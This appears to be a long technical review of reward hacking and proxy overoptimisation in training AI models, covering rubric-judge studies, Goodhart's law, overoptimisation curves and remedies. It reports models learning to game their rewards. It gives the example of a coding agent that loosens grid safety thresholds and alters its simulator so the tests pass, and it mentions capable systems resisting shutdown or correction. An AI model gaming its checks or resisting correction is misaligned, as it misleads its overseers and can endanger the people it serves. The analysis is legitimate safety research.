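On a sample of answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong judge agreed on 92% of both. During training, the weak judge's scores rose steeply, while the panel's improved much less and then levelled off. The researchers measured the weighted share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Models two and four times as large showed the same rise with the weak judge, so training a more capable model did not prevent it.

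The most common mistake, about a third of the total, was giving full credit when an answer met only one of a criterion's two requirements. The judges also credited claims that the answer only implied, or counted remarks on the right general topic as meeting a criterion. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but about one-seventh as often.

To look for flaws in the rubrics themselves, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong judge to the original model. When the panel of three models had the rubric, it preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model scored 1.07 higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The likely reason,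 as in the ankle example, is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included. In the rubrics the researchers analysed, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% for being correct or for leaving something out. A rubric's author can list the facts an answer should mention much more easily than all the ways it might mislead.

The reversal is probably somewhat exaggerated. The judges without a rubric were still told to pay special attention to factual errors and to mark a long list with several mistakes below a short, accurate answer, which favours the original model. Each setting also had only one training run. Language models did all the judging, although the panel agreed with medical and science experts about as well as such experts agree with one another.

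In September 2026, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues reported what looks like the opposite result in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They tried 52 models as judges, picked twelve, and used them to train Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions. Three frontier models then scored the trained models' answers. The table shows some results for the largest trained model on medical questions from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The model scored 0.33 before training. Agreement is an F1 score, which equals 1 for a perfect match and falls when a judge wrongly gives or withholds credit.

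| Judge used in training | Agreement with frontier judges | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT oss 20B | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.53 | 0.34 |

The judge with the highest agreement in the table produced a much smaller gain than two judges with lower agreement. Judging 1,000 tasks cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the frontier judges, and 45 cents with Gemma 4 26B. Across the three fields, Gemma still achieved 95% of the improvement that the best judge in each comparison did. However, the researchers chose Gemma after seeing the results, and they never trained with a frontier judge from the scoring panel, so it is unknown how much better one would have done.

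The paper's title overstates the results for the weakest judges. LFM2 24B agreed with the frontier judges on only about half the criteria, and the smallest model trained with it as the judge ended up giving answers about one token long. Training with Qwen3 8B as the judge also went badly, even though it agreed with the frontier judges fairly well, and Plesner and colleagues could not find out why.

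The two studies mostly measured different errors. Plesner and colleagues asked whether a judge's mistakes in applying a rubric lower the final score on that same rubric. Their frontier judges used the same rubrics as the training judges, so their scores could not reveal a flaw in the rubrics. The reversal that Mahmoud and colleagues found could have happened in every run without changing any number in the table. Something similar may have happened on the legal and financial questions, where answers grew from around 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, close to the limit of 5,000. Plesner and colleagues ran no test for reward hacking and say they cannot tell useful detail from padding.

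The studies' results on judging mistakes are closer than they look where the two overlap. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested their medical models on HealthBench, and training with the weak judge did improve the model. Its score peaked at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Their figures imply that it still finished with a little over half the gain from the strong judge. Plesner and colleagues trained for only about 100 steps on HealthBench. By a rough calculation from both studies' training details, Mahmoud's weak-judge run had generated about four times as many answers by its peak as Plesner's entire run. Plesner and colleagues may have stopped training before the score would have started to fall.

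The kind of grading mistake matters, as well as how many there are. In an earlier coding experiment cited by Plesner and colleagues, randomly flipping up to 20% of the test results lowered performance by only about 1 point. But a judge that consistently gives full credit for half an answer teaches the model to give half-answers. Measuring the judge's agreement on a sample collected before training cannot show how often the model will learn to exploit this mistake.

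Some disagreement remains. Both studies used GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in the Scale AI experiment, but in the later one Gemma 4 26B did slightly better on HealthBench despite lower agreement. Neither study ran controlled repeats, so a gap of two or three points could be chance. A cheap judge looks like a reasonable choice for a short training run if someone checks the results by other means, and a better judge would still not make up for criteria missing from the rubric.

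### Changing the criteria during training

A model can learn to exploit a fixed rubric, so one response is to keep changing the rubric. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) first measured how quickly training on a single criterion stops improving a model's stories. They trained models on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence. Performance on that criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined.

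Their method therefore adds a new criterion every 100 steps. The newest gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the other half. The method scores stories by comparison because marks out of ten bunch together near the top as a model improves, whereas one story in a pair is always better than the other. The model writes eight stories for a prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model compares them in pairs on each criterion. A story that beats five of the other seven earns 5/7, or about 0.71.

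On a test of short fiction, a 4-billion-parameter model beat its original version 73.9% of the time after this training, compared with 57.5% after training on a fixed rubric. Three professional annotators preferred its stories to the original model's in 70.5% of comparisons, but they did not compare its stories with the fixed-rubric model's. On HealthBench, the improvement was 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for the fixed rubric. Pairwise comparison made a large difference in fiction but very little on HealthBench. Motwani and colleagues think this is because the health criteria were easier to check, so absolute scores were already informative.

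These results weaken the case for blaming everything on the judge, since the judge here was the small model's own starting version and the stories still improved for more than 1,000 steps. They don't solve the problem of missing criteria, because people wrote the full list beforehand and changing the order of the criteria can't add a quality that the list omits.

### Transfer from checkable to uncheckable tasks

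Developers might avoid most of this trouble if training on tasks with exact checks also made models better at everything else. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites a February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, for the idea that reinforcement learning on an ever wider range of mostly checkable tasks will generalise in this way. This hope is reasonable because planning, noticing one's own mistakes and keeping track of a long argument are useful in law and history as well as in mathematics.

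Transfer among checkable tasks is well documented. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* reports that training on its 1,700 tasks improved a coding model on all six outside benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. On one benchmark of builds lasting several hours, the model went from completing one task in twenty to completing five in twenty. But all six benchmarks are programming tests, so the result doesn't show whether the model improved at tasks without a test.

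*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) varied the prompts and the type of reward separately. Training on chat prompts with a reward model improved mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics with exact checks. Open-ended answers improved substantially only with a reward model, and they improved more when the prompts were also open-ended. When the reward came from a verifier, open-ended answers soon stopped improving, regardless of the prompts.

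This is evidence against the hope, though only for small models giving single answers without extended reasoning. The mathematics gains may also have depended little on the reward. Plesner and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which a mathematics model improved even with random rewards, which later researchers attributed to a side effect of the training algorithm and to contaminated data. If almost any reward brings out mathematical ability that a model already has, successful transfer to mathematics is weak evidence about transfer in general.

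Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, object on different grounds. They call a task crisp if it has clear criteria for success and fuzzy if it doesn't. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as telling whether a picture shows a bus. They worry about the ones that are hard to supervise because human judgement is systematically wrong. Their main example is deciding whether a body of research shows that a new AI system is safe to deploy.

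Models already write well even though writing has no exact check, which could be taken as evidence that skills transfer from mathematics. Bowkis and colleagues reply that writing is easy to supervise. Developers have trained models on human feedback about writing and similar tasks, which explains the skill without any transfer. On hard-to-supervise tasks, human feedback would teach models to make the mistakes that people fail to notice.

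Some researchers argue that even if a skill learned on a proxy task transfers to the intended task, nobody could confirm it by looking at the results. Suppose developers want a model that can design experiments to reveal whether another model is honest. They might train it to predict the outcomes of existing honesty tests, which they can score, and hope that the skill carries over. To check whether it has, they would need to judge the new experiments, but if they could do that reliably, they could have trained the model on those judgements instead.

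This argument is strongest where mistakes do serious harm and feedback comes late or never. In much of science, later experiments expose earlier errors, so a field can make progress with flawed judges. Developers can also test transfer indirectly. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts can judge but non-experts cannot. Non-experts would supervise the training, and experts would then check whether the model had learned to do the work or only to convince non-experts. Another option is to use research finished after the model's training data ended, so that the evaluators know the answer but the model does not. Success on such tests would make it more credible that training transfers to tasks that even experts judge badly, but that conclusion would still be an extrapolation.

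### Many narrow proxies

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose a way to make that kind of testing systematic. Developers would write many narrow proxies instead of one for the whole goal, train the system on some, and test it on others it has not seen in training. Their theory, Aligned-PAC learning, is named after "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, the standard mathematical account of when success on a sample of examples extends to new ones. In Aligned-PAC learning, the sample includes requirements as well as examples.

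Each requirement has a loss function $\ell$, a distribution $D$ of situations in which it applies, and a threshold $\tau$ for the highest acceptable average loss. $T$ is a distribution over all such requirements. The objective is to find the system $h$ that minimises

$$\Pr_{(\ell,D,\tau)\sim T}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[\ell(h,x)]>\tau\,\Big]$$

The objective is the probability that, for a randomly chosen requirement, the system's average loss over the situations that requirement covers is above the threshold.

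The threshold distinguishes this from a weighted sum. In the driving example, a single imitation loss rewarded a model for predicting lane position slightly better even if it was deadly around rare hazards. With thresholds, one requirement might allow an imitation loss of up to 0.30 in ordinary traffic, and another a collision probability of up to 0.001 in a collection of hazardous scenes. Model A has an imitation loss of 0.20 and a collision probability of 0.5. Model B has an imitation loss of 0.29 and a collision probability of 0.0005. If the two requirements are equally likely, A violates one and scores 0.5, while B violates neither and scores 0, where lower is better. A's better predictions don't improve its score, because an imitation loss of 0.29 already meets the requirement. The hazards also count for half of the objective, however rarely they occur on the road.

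A developer can hold back some requirements from training, just as they already hold back examples. Mahmoud and colleagues did something like this on a small scale when they took the rubric away from their judges. The model that did well on the rubric had become much less concise, and conciseness had played almost no part in the training reward.

The basic validation theorem states how many fresh requirements such a test needs. It measures a violation as the square of the amount by which the average loss exceeds the threshold, with losses and thresholds between 0 and 1. It then estimates how much larger the average violation is on requirements in general than on the training ones. To get within $\epsilon$ of the true difference with probability at least $1-\delta$, the number of fresh proxies to draw is

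$$N=\left\lceil\frac{8\ln(4/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}\right\rceil$$

with $\lceil 1/\epsilon\rceil$ examples for each. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, that comes to 3,506 requirements with ten examples each. An error of 0.1 is quite coarse, because a system that missed every threshold by 0.3 would have an average violation of only 0.09. Bringing the error down to 0.01 takes about 350,000 requirements. The theory includes a cleverer estimator that uses fewer examples in total, but also a proof that the number of requirements must grow in this way in the worst case.

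A simpler test, which takes much less work, is to draw some fresh requirements and accept the system only if it passes all of them. With 120 requirements and 35 examples for each, a system that misses its threshold by more than 0.1 on over 5% of requirements has at most a 5% chance of passing. However, the test can reject a good system by chance, particularly one that only just meets its thresholds.

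Both results assume that the fresh requirements are independent random draws from $T$, and that the system was finished before anyone drew them. If developers use the test results to improve the system, they need new requirements for the next test. A much larger assumption is that $T$ represents what people want. The guarantees cover only the requirements that $T$ can produce, weighted by how often it produces them. Ten thousand variations on stopping at a stop sign would meet the numerical condition but would not test how the system behaves around cyclists. A situation that nobody thought of, like the vase in the robot's path, has probability zero under $T$.

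Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge this and suggest that an AI agent could generate the requirements from a description of the goal. That would make it practical to produce thousands of them, but the test and the system being tested might then share blind spots, especially if both came from similar models.

One training method repeatedly shifts weight towards the requirements that the system is failing. The resulting system provably satisfies all the training requirements if ordinary training works well enough at each round and some single system could satisfy every requirement by a margin. The second condition fails when people want incompatible things. The guarantee covers only the training requirements, and in general we don't know how many of those a learner needs before it will also satisfy unseen ones.

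The proposal makes goals easier to specify. People find it simpler to write a hundred specific demands on a driver than a formula for good driving, and a missing demand does less harm if each of the others has its own threshold. But someone still has to be able to score how well each demand is met. In the tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues, human judgement is unreliable even on parts of the task, so a larger collection of proxies would repeat the same mistake many times.

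## What happens when a proxy is optimised hard

Suppose a developer generates 1,000 candidate answers to a question, scores each one with a proxy and keeps the highest scorer. The true values of the answers follow a standard normal distribution, so they average 0 and about one in six is above 1. Each score is the answer's true value plus an independent, normally distributed error. With a perfect proxy, the winner's expected true value would be 3.24. It falls to about 2.9 when the error has a standard deviation of 0.5, and to about 1.45 when the standard deviation is 2.

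In the noisier case the winner's score averages about 7.2, so most of the score is luck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the rule for normal errors. If $V$ is the true value, $X$ the error and $U=V+X$ the score, and both $V$ and $X$ average zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U=u]=u\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}(V)}{\operatorname{Var}(V)+\operatorname{Var}(X)}$$

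With an error of standard deviation 2, the fraction is 1/(1 + 4), so on average a fifth of any score is real.

More search still helps. Choosing from a million answers raises the expected true value from 2.9 to about 4.35 with the small error, and from 1.45 to about 2.2 with the large one. The gap between the winner's score and its true value also grows, from 5.8 to 8.7 with the large error, so a developer who believed the scores would be increasingly disappointed even though the answers were improving.

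### Rare, enormous errors

The result changes if the error has a heavy-tailed distribution and so is occasionally enormous. In such a distribution, the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as $x$ grows. Suppose the error is always at least 1 and exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$. Only about three answers in ten million have a true value above 5, while one in a hundred has an error above 10. Nearly every answer that scores above 10 is therefore an ordinary one with a large error.

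About 17% of answers score above 3, and their true value averages roughly 0.8. The 1% that score above 10 average 0.2, and the one in 10,000 that score above 100 average 0.02, so stricter selection loses nearly all the gain. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the threshold rises, the expected true value of whatever passes approaches that of a random pick. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value rises without limit.

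Kwa and colleagues then checked two small open reward models for heavy tails. They used one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. Scores for random token strings were harder to classify. Light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues also think the errors are probably not independent of quality in practice.

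If a proxy's errors are independent of an answer's true quality, choosing the highest-scoring answer may be no better than picking one at random, but it can't be worse on average, because a better answer always needs a smaller error in its favour to reach a given score. Selection can only do harm if large errors of this kind occur disproportionately with bad answers.

### How the true value can fall

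Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out two cases in which the error depends on the true value. In the first, both are normal. If the true value has variance $a$, the error variance $b$ and their covariance is $c$, the expected true value at a high score $m$ is about

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

As long as the true value varies more than the error, selecting for higher proxy scores keeps raising the average quality of the selected answers. But the correlation between score and true value among those answers falls towards zero, so the proxy becomes poor at ranking the best ones. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign.

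Without the condition on the variances, the formula can turn negative. With $a=1$, $b=4$ and $c=-1.5$, it equals $-0.25m$, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers has an expected true value of about −1.15. But with such a proxy, higher scores go with lower true value even before any optimisation, so a developer who checked a few dozen ordinary answers would probably notice.

In their second case, the true value averages 1 and can't go below 0. The error has the same $1/x^2$ tail as before, but its large values occur mainly when the true value is small. Answers that score above 100 then have an average true value of about 0.0001, close to the worst possible. A lighter tail makes this worse. If the chance of an error above $x$ were $1/x^3$, the average would be about 0.000001. Tail weight alone is therefore not enough to judge whether a proxy is dangerous.

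El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had earlier separated a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm. Another classification, by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant in 2018, goes by cause. Gao and colleagues apply its four types to reward models:

- Regressional: choosing high scores also chooses lucky errors, as in the example of the 1,000 answers.
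- Extremal: a relationship that held over the usual range breaks down outside it. If longer answers were better in all the comparisons raters made, a reward model may go on rewarding length long after it stops helping.
- Causal: the proxy and the goal share a cause. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, but padding an answer only makes it long.
- Adversarial: the system being optimised actively manipulates the measure.

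None of these explains why good things that nobody measured should get worse. For that, the usual explanation is competition for resources.

### Proxies that leave something out

Suppose a system divides ten units of effort between $x$ and $y$, and the true value is $\sqrt{x}+\sqrt{y}$, so both matter equally and each has diminishing returns. The proxy measures only $x$.

| $x$ (the proxy) | $y$ | True value |
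|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

A system that starts with one unit on $x$ improves the overall result at first, because $x$ is neglected. After the even split, losses elsewhere outweigh every further gain on the proxy. Someone who watched only the first four steps would have good evidence that the proxy works.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) generalises this. In its model, the world has several attributes that people value, each with a lowest possible level, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. A robot maximises a proxy that depends on only some of these attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lowest level. Otherwise the robot could score higher by lowering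 a missing attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise one in the proxy.

Their example is a feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. An even split gives 5 to each, totalling 20. Well-being is very hard to measure, so suppose the designers reward only revenue and engagement. If no attribute can go below zero, the system ends with about 7.07 on each of those two and zero on the others, totalling 14.1.

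Economists had studied the same problem among people. In Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 multitask model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure the results of only some. Weak incentives can then be better than strong ones, and Holmström and Milgrom applied the model to argue for paying teachers a fixed salary.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem goes further than the claim about missing attributes. It guarantees that optimising an incomplete proxy eventually pushes true value below any given level, however low, provided that some missing attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy exactly when the model meets a condition called compactness. Roughly, compactness means that if the world keeps changing in any one direction, it must eventually run out of resources or become worse than any level chosen in advance. A model meets this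 condition if each attribute has diminishing returns and the resources each attribute requires don't shrink towards zero.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition because it is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the guarantee requires an attribute that can fall very far, and real attributes may not be able to. Suppose the system with ten units starts with two on $x$, two on $y$ and six idle, for a true value of 2.83. Maximising $x$ raises the true value to 3.16, which is a poor use of ten units but better than doing nothing.

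Compactness is too strong because it excludes any true value with a lower bound. In the square-root example, the total can never fall below zero, so nothing can make it arbitrarily bad, but optimising the proxy can still do harm. Neth also points out that unbounded values cause problems for decisions under uncertainty.

Neth offers two replacement conditions. Minimal Balance requires that in every best feasible state, at least one attribute missing from the proxy is above its lowest level. When this holds, maximising the proxy can't reach the best outcome. Actual Balance requires that some missing attribute is above its lowest level now, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its lowest level is worse than the present one. When this holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they were at the start.

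The square-root example always meets Minimal Balance, because the best split is even. It meets Actual Balance from a start of nine and one, where the true value falls from 4.00 to 3.16, but not from two and two, where the true value rises. Neth proposes two measures of the damage. The ideal loss compares the result with the best possible outcome, which gives 4.47 − 3.16 = 1.31. The actual loss compares the result with the starting point, which gives 0.84 from nine and one and −0.33 from two and two. Working out the true objective and maximising it would be worthwhile if the effort required, measured in the same units, came to less than 1.31.

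These conditions seem better than compactness, mainly because someone could check them in a real case. A university that rewards publication counts can ask whether a department whose papers had no significance would be worse than the one it has. However, Actual Balance comes close to assuming its own conclusion. The first theorem already establishes that missing attributes end at their lowest, and Actual Balance adds only that this would be worse than now. Neth's argument and the original theorem both describe where a system ends up if it keeps optimising until there is nothing left to gain, but not how long the decline takes.

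Sometimes a proxy with a missing attribute does no damage. In another of Neth's examples, $x+y$ can be at most 5, the true value is $x+2y$ and the proxy is $y$. Putting everything into $y$ maximises both the proxy and the true value.

### Why a proxy that never misleads is so rare

Perhaps a careful designer could find a proxy for which higher scores never mean worse results. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call such a proxy unhackable. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected reward of a policy $\pi$, a proxy is unhackable when there are no two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

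$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')>J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi')<J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms, which the owner would value more. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. The robot can raise its score only by cleaning at least one more of the two rewarded rooms, and that gain is at least as large as any loss from leaving the kitchen dirty.

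This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, and another always cleans the kitchen. The first has the higher expected proxy reward, 0.5 against 0, but the lower expected true reward, 0.5 against 1. Adjusting a policy's probabilities can trade any small amount of one thing for any small amount of another. To get all these trades right, a proxy must rank policies exactly as the true reward does. Skalse and colleagues prove this for the set of all policies, leaving aside rewards that are the same for every policy. The result also holds when comparing only near-optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones.

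For any finite list of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. A developer choosing among ten finished models has such a list, but the theorem doesn't help anyone find the proxy without knowing the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues say their definition of a hackable proxy is arguably too strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it underrates an excellent policy, even one that training would never find. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to learn to solve climate change. The definition also does not account for the size of a proxy's mistakes. Almost every useful proxy is therefore hackable in this sense, and experiments are needed to tell whether training will find the bad policies.

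### Measured curves

In 2022, Gao and colleagues ran the best-known experiment. Asking people to judge hundreds of thousands of answers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences as proxies, optimised against those, and measured how the gold score changed.

To measure how far optimisation had gone, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the optimised policy and the starting policy give to each output:

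$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

It is zero if the policies are identical. Generating $n$ answers and keeping the top scorer, known as best-of-$n$ sampling, gives a divergence of $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is 5.9 for $n$ = 1,000 and 10.0 for $n$ = 60,000. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, they found that the gold score $R$ followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

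where RL stands for reinforcement learning and the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. They proposed the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results up to $n$ = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

The best-of-$n$ curve is a parabola. Its slope, $\alpha-2\beta d$, is zero at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, where the gold score reaches its peak of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. Take the made-up values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$. The peak is at $d=2.5$, which corresponds to about 1,400 candidates, and the score there is 1.25. With 60,000 candidates the score is down to 1.16. It doesn't return to zero until $d=5$, or roughly 200 billion candidates. (For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$.)

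The term $\alpha d$ is expected from the example of the 1,000 answers. The best of $n$ normal draws is roughly $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above average, so this gap grows nearly in proportion to $d$, and independent error only makes the slope shallower. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the downward term to extremal failure. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. Larger policies overoptimised by about the same amount as smaller ones.

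Later work has mostly found the same rise and then fall. Karwowski, Bai and Griffin (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found that this pattern was common across a wide range of simulated environments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. The medical model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with a weak judge also improved and then declined.

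The main change since then concerns data. Gao and colleagues saw that more comparisons helped but found no clean law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

The derivation again treats responses as normal draws, and it assumes that comparisons provide no information about responses they don't include. $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, so the best possible choice is the best of those, and its value grows as the square root of $\log M$. Increasing the divergence beyond about $\log M$ brings no further gain. By the formula alone, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 40%.

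They tested the data side of this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, choosing among up to 8,192 responses to each prompt. They didn't train a policy or use human raters. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. Plain $\log M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the preference labels were noisy. With the larger proxies and clean labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ had a small but statistically significant advantage. The evidence is therefore strong for slow, logarithmic growth but weaker for the square root.

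Their theory explains why the true reward rises and then levels off, but not why it falls. The proxy in their proof is the best possible estimate of the true reward from the available comparisons, and optimising such an estimate can't lower the expected true reward. A fall must come from a reward model that generalises beyond what its data support, for example by always scoring longer answers higher.

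Better judges don't necessarily fix that. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes experiments with reward models that reason before giving a score. On a fixed set of answers, they beat models that only give a score, but the advantage shrank, and often reversed, when developers optimised a policy against the reward models.

### Stopping, staying close and revising

If the true value first rises and then falls, an obvious remedy is to stop near the peak. Neth notes that this takes less knowledge than measuring the true value, since someone only has to notice whether things are getting better or worse. The timing also doesn't have to be exact when the curve is smooth. In the square-root example, going from five units on the proxy to seven lowers the true value by less than 0.1, while the last unit alone lowers it by 0.84.

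Early stopping can fail when the true reward drops suddenly. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising. Early stopping also fails when the harm takes years to appear, as it might in a school. Neth adds that a capable system might resist being switched off.

Another remedy is to keep the new policy close to one that people already trust, usually by subtracting from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the two policies. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like early stopping. It made the gold score level off sooner, but the score at any divergence was no higher than without the penalty. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

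Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail completely if proxy scores are heavy-tailed. If a proxy's score exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$ under the trusted policy, for example, scores above a million occur once in a trillion outputs. A new policy that produces them once in 100,000 outputs and otherwise behaves as before gains at least 10 points of average score. Because the policy has hardly changed, the divergence is less than 0.0002 and the true quality of its outputs is almost the same.

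The reward models they tested did not allow this. They searched for strings of text that Starling scored unusually highly. A policy that produced the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would gain only 0.026 points, a very small gain for a divergence of about 13. The theorem also shows only that such policies exist, and training may never find them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest staying close in a different sense, by keeping everything outside the proxy unchanged. If $x$ and $y$ started at two units each, with six units idle, the system could raise $x$ to eight while $y$ stayed at two, for a true value of 4.24 instead of 3.16. But to follow this rule, the system would need information about which things outside the proxy matter.

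They also suggest revising the proxy as results come in. At each step, people would have the robot trade the attribute that currently matters least for the one that matters most, and hold the rest constant. They prove that this reaches the best possible state, given compactness and some further conditions on the shape of the problem. Neth objects that the method requires people to measure every attribute and how much each contributes to the true value, and people who could do that wouldn't need a proxy.

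A less ambitious version is to collect fresh human judgements during training and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting one long optimisation into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds $\beta d\log k$ to the final score. Going from one round to two therefore adds as much as going from eight to sixteen. The estimate assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first, and that the distances covered in the rounds add up. The 2026 survey also reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation, with smaller gains each time. Retraining helps with answers that have drifted out of the reward model's range, but not with qualities that the raters can't see.

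These remedies work best in combination because they fail for different reasons. Early stopping works only if someone notices the harm in time, a KL penalty only if the proxy's errors aren't too extreme, and revising the proxy only if the feedback used is better than the old proxy.

### Should optimisation have a limit?

Two recent papers argue that improving a fixed objective will never be enough and that developers should limit optimisation itself. In October 2025, Maier and colleagues argued that any objective for a general-purpose system will differ from what its developers want, and that training will add more errors. Nobody can calculate in advance when further optimisation becomes harmful, they said, because that would require a mathematical description of the true goal. Passing that point could also be irreversible, because systems that act on their own have a reason to stay switched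 on, gather resources and resist correction, which help with almost any objective. The researchers call for limiting optimisation, with a safety margin, by either stopping training early or restricting the model's size.

Their use of the mathematics is too pessimistic. They write that avoiding the strong form of Goodhart's law requires the error to have a thinner tail than the goal. In the example of the 1,000 answers, an error of standard deviation 2 has a thicker tail than the true value, yet more search kept helping. A heavy-tailed error that is independent of the true value removes the gain but does no harm. Harm requires large errors to go with bad outcomes. Competition for resources makes this plausible, but the tail results don't establish it.

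The second argument, from March 2026, depends less on tails. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a designer who fixes a reward for outcomes before a very capable agent learns how the world works. They compare a robot with random controls, which falls over and lies there, with a superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward and rearranges the world into something nobody wanted. The danger grows with ability because an incompetent agent is fairly safe.

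One example is a coding agent that manages software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could forbid both actions, but there are too many other ways to go wrong to list them all.

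They express this as a minimum amount of information. Let $t$ be the lowest acceptable value, $\varepsilon$ roughly the value that comes from optimising an unrelated reward, and $p$ the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, taking the outcome for which this is highest. To be safe, the reward must carry at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\left[t\log_2\frac{t}{\varepsilon}+(1-t)\log_2\frac{1-t}{1-\varepsilon}\right]$$

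bits of information about what the designer wants. The bracket reflects how hard it is to identify a safe outcome. The factor $1/p$ appears because any given safe outcome may turn out to be unattainable, so the agent needs a long list of alternatives.

Whether this is prohibitive depends on numbers that nobody has measured. With $t$ = 0.5, $\varepsilon$ = 0.01 and $p$ = one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues envisage terabytes for each outcome and millions or billions of outcomes. For the bracket alone to reach a terabyte, $\varepsilon$ would have to be around $2^{-16\text{ trillion}}$. That is a very strong assumption, though not an absurd one if an outcome is a detailed record of years of events and almost any random change to it would be a disaster.

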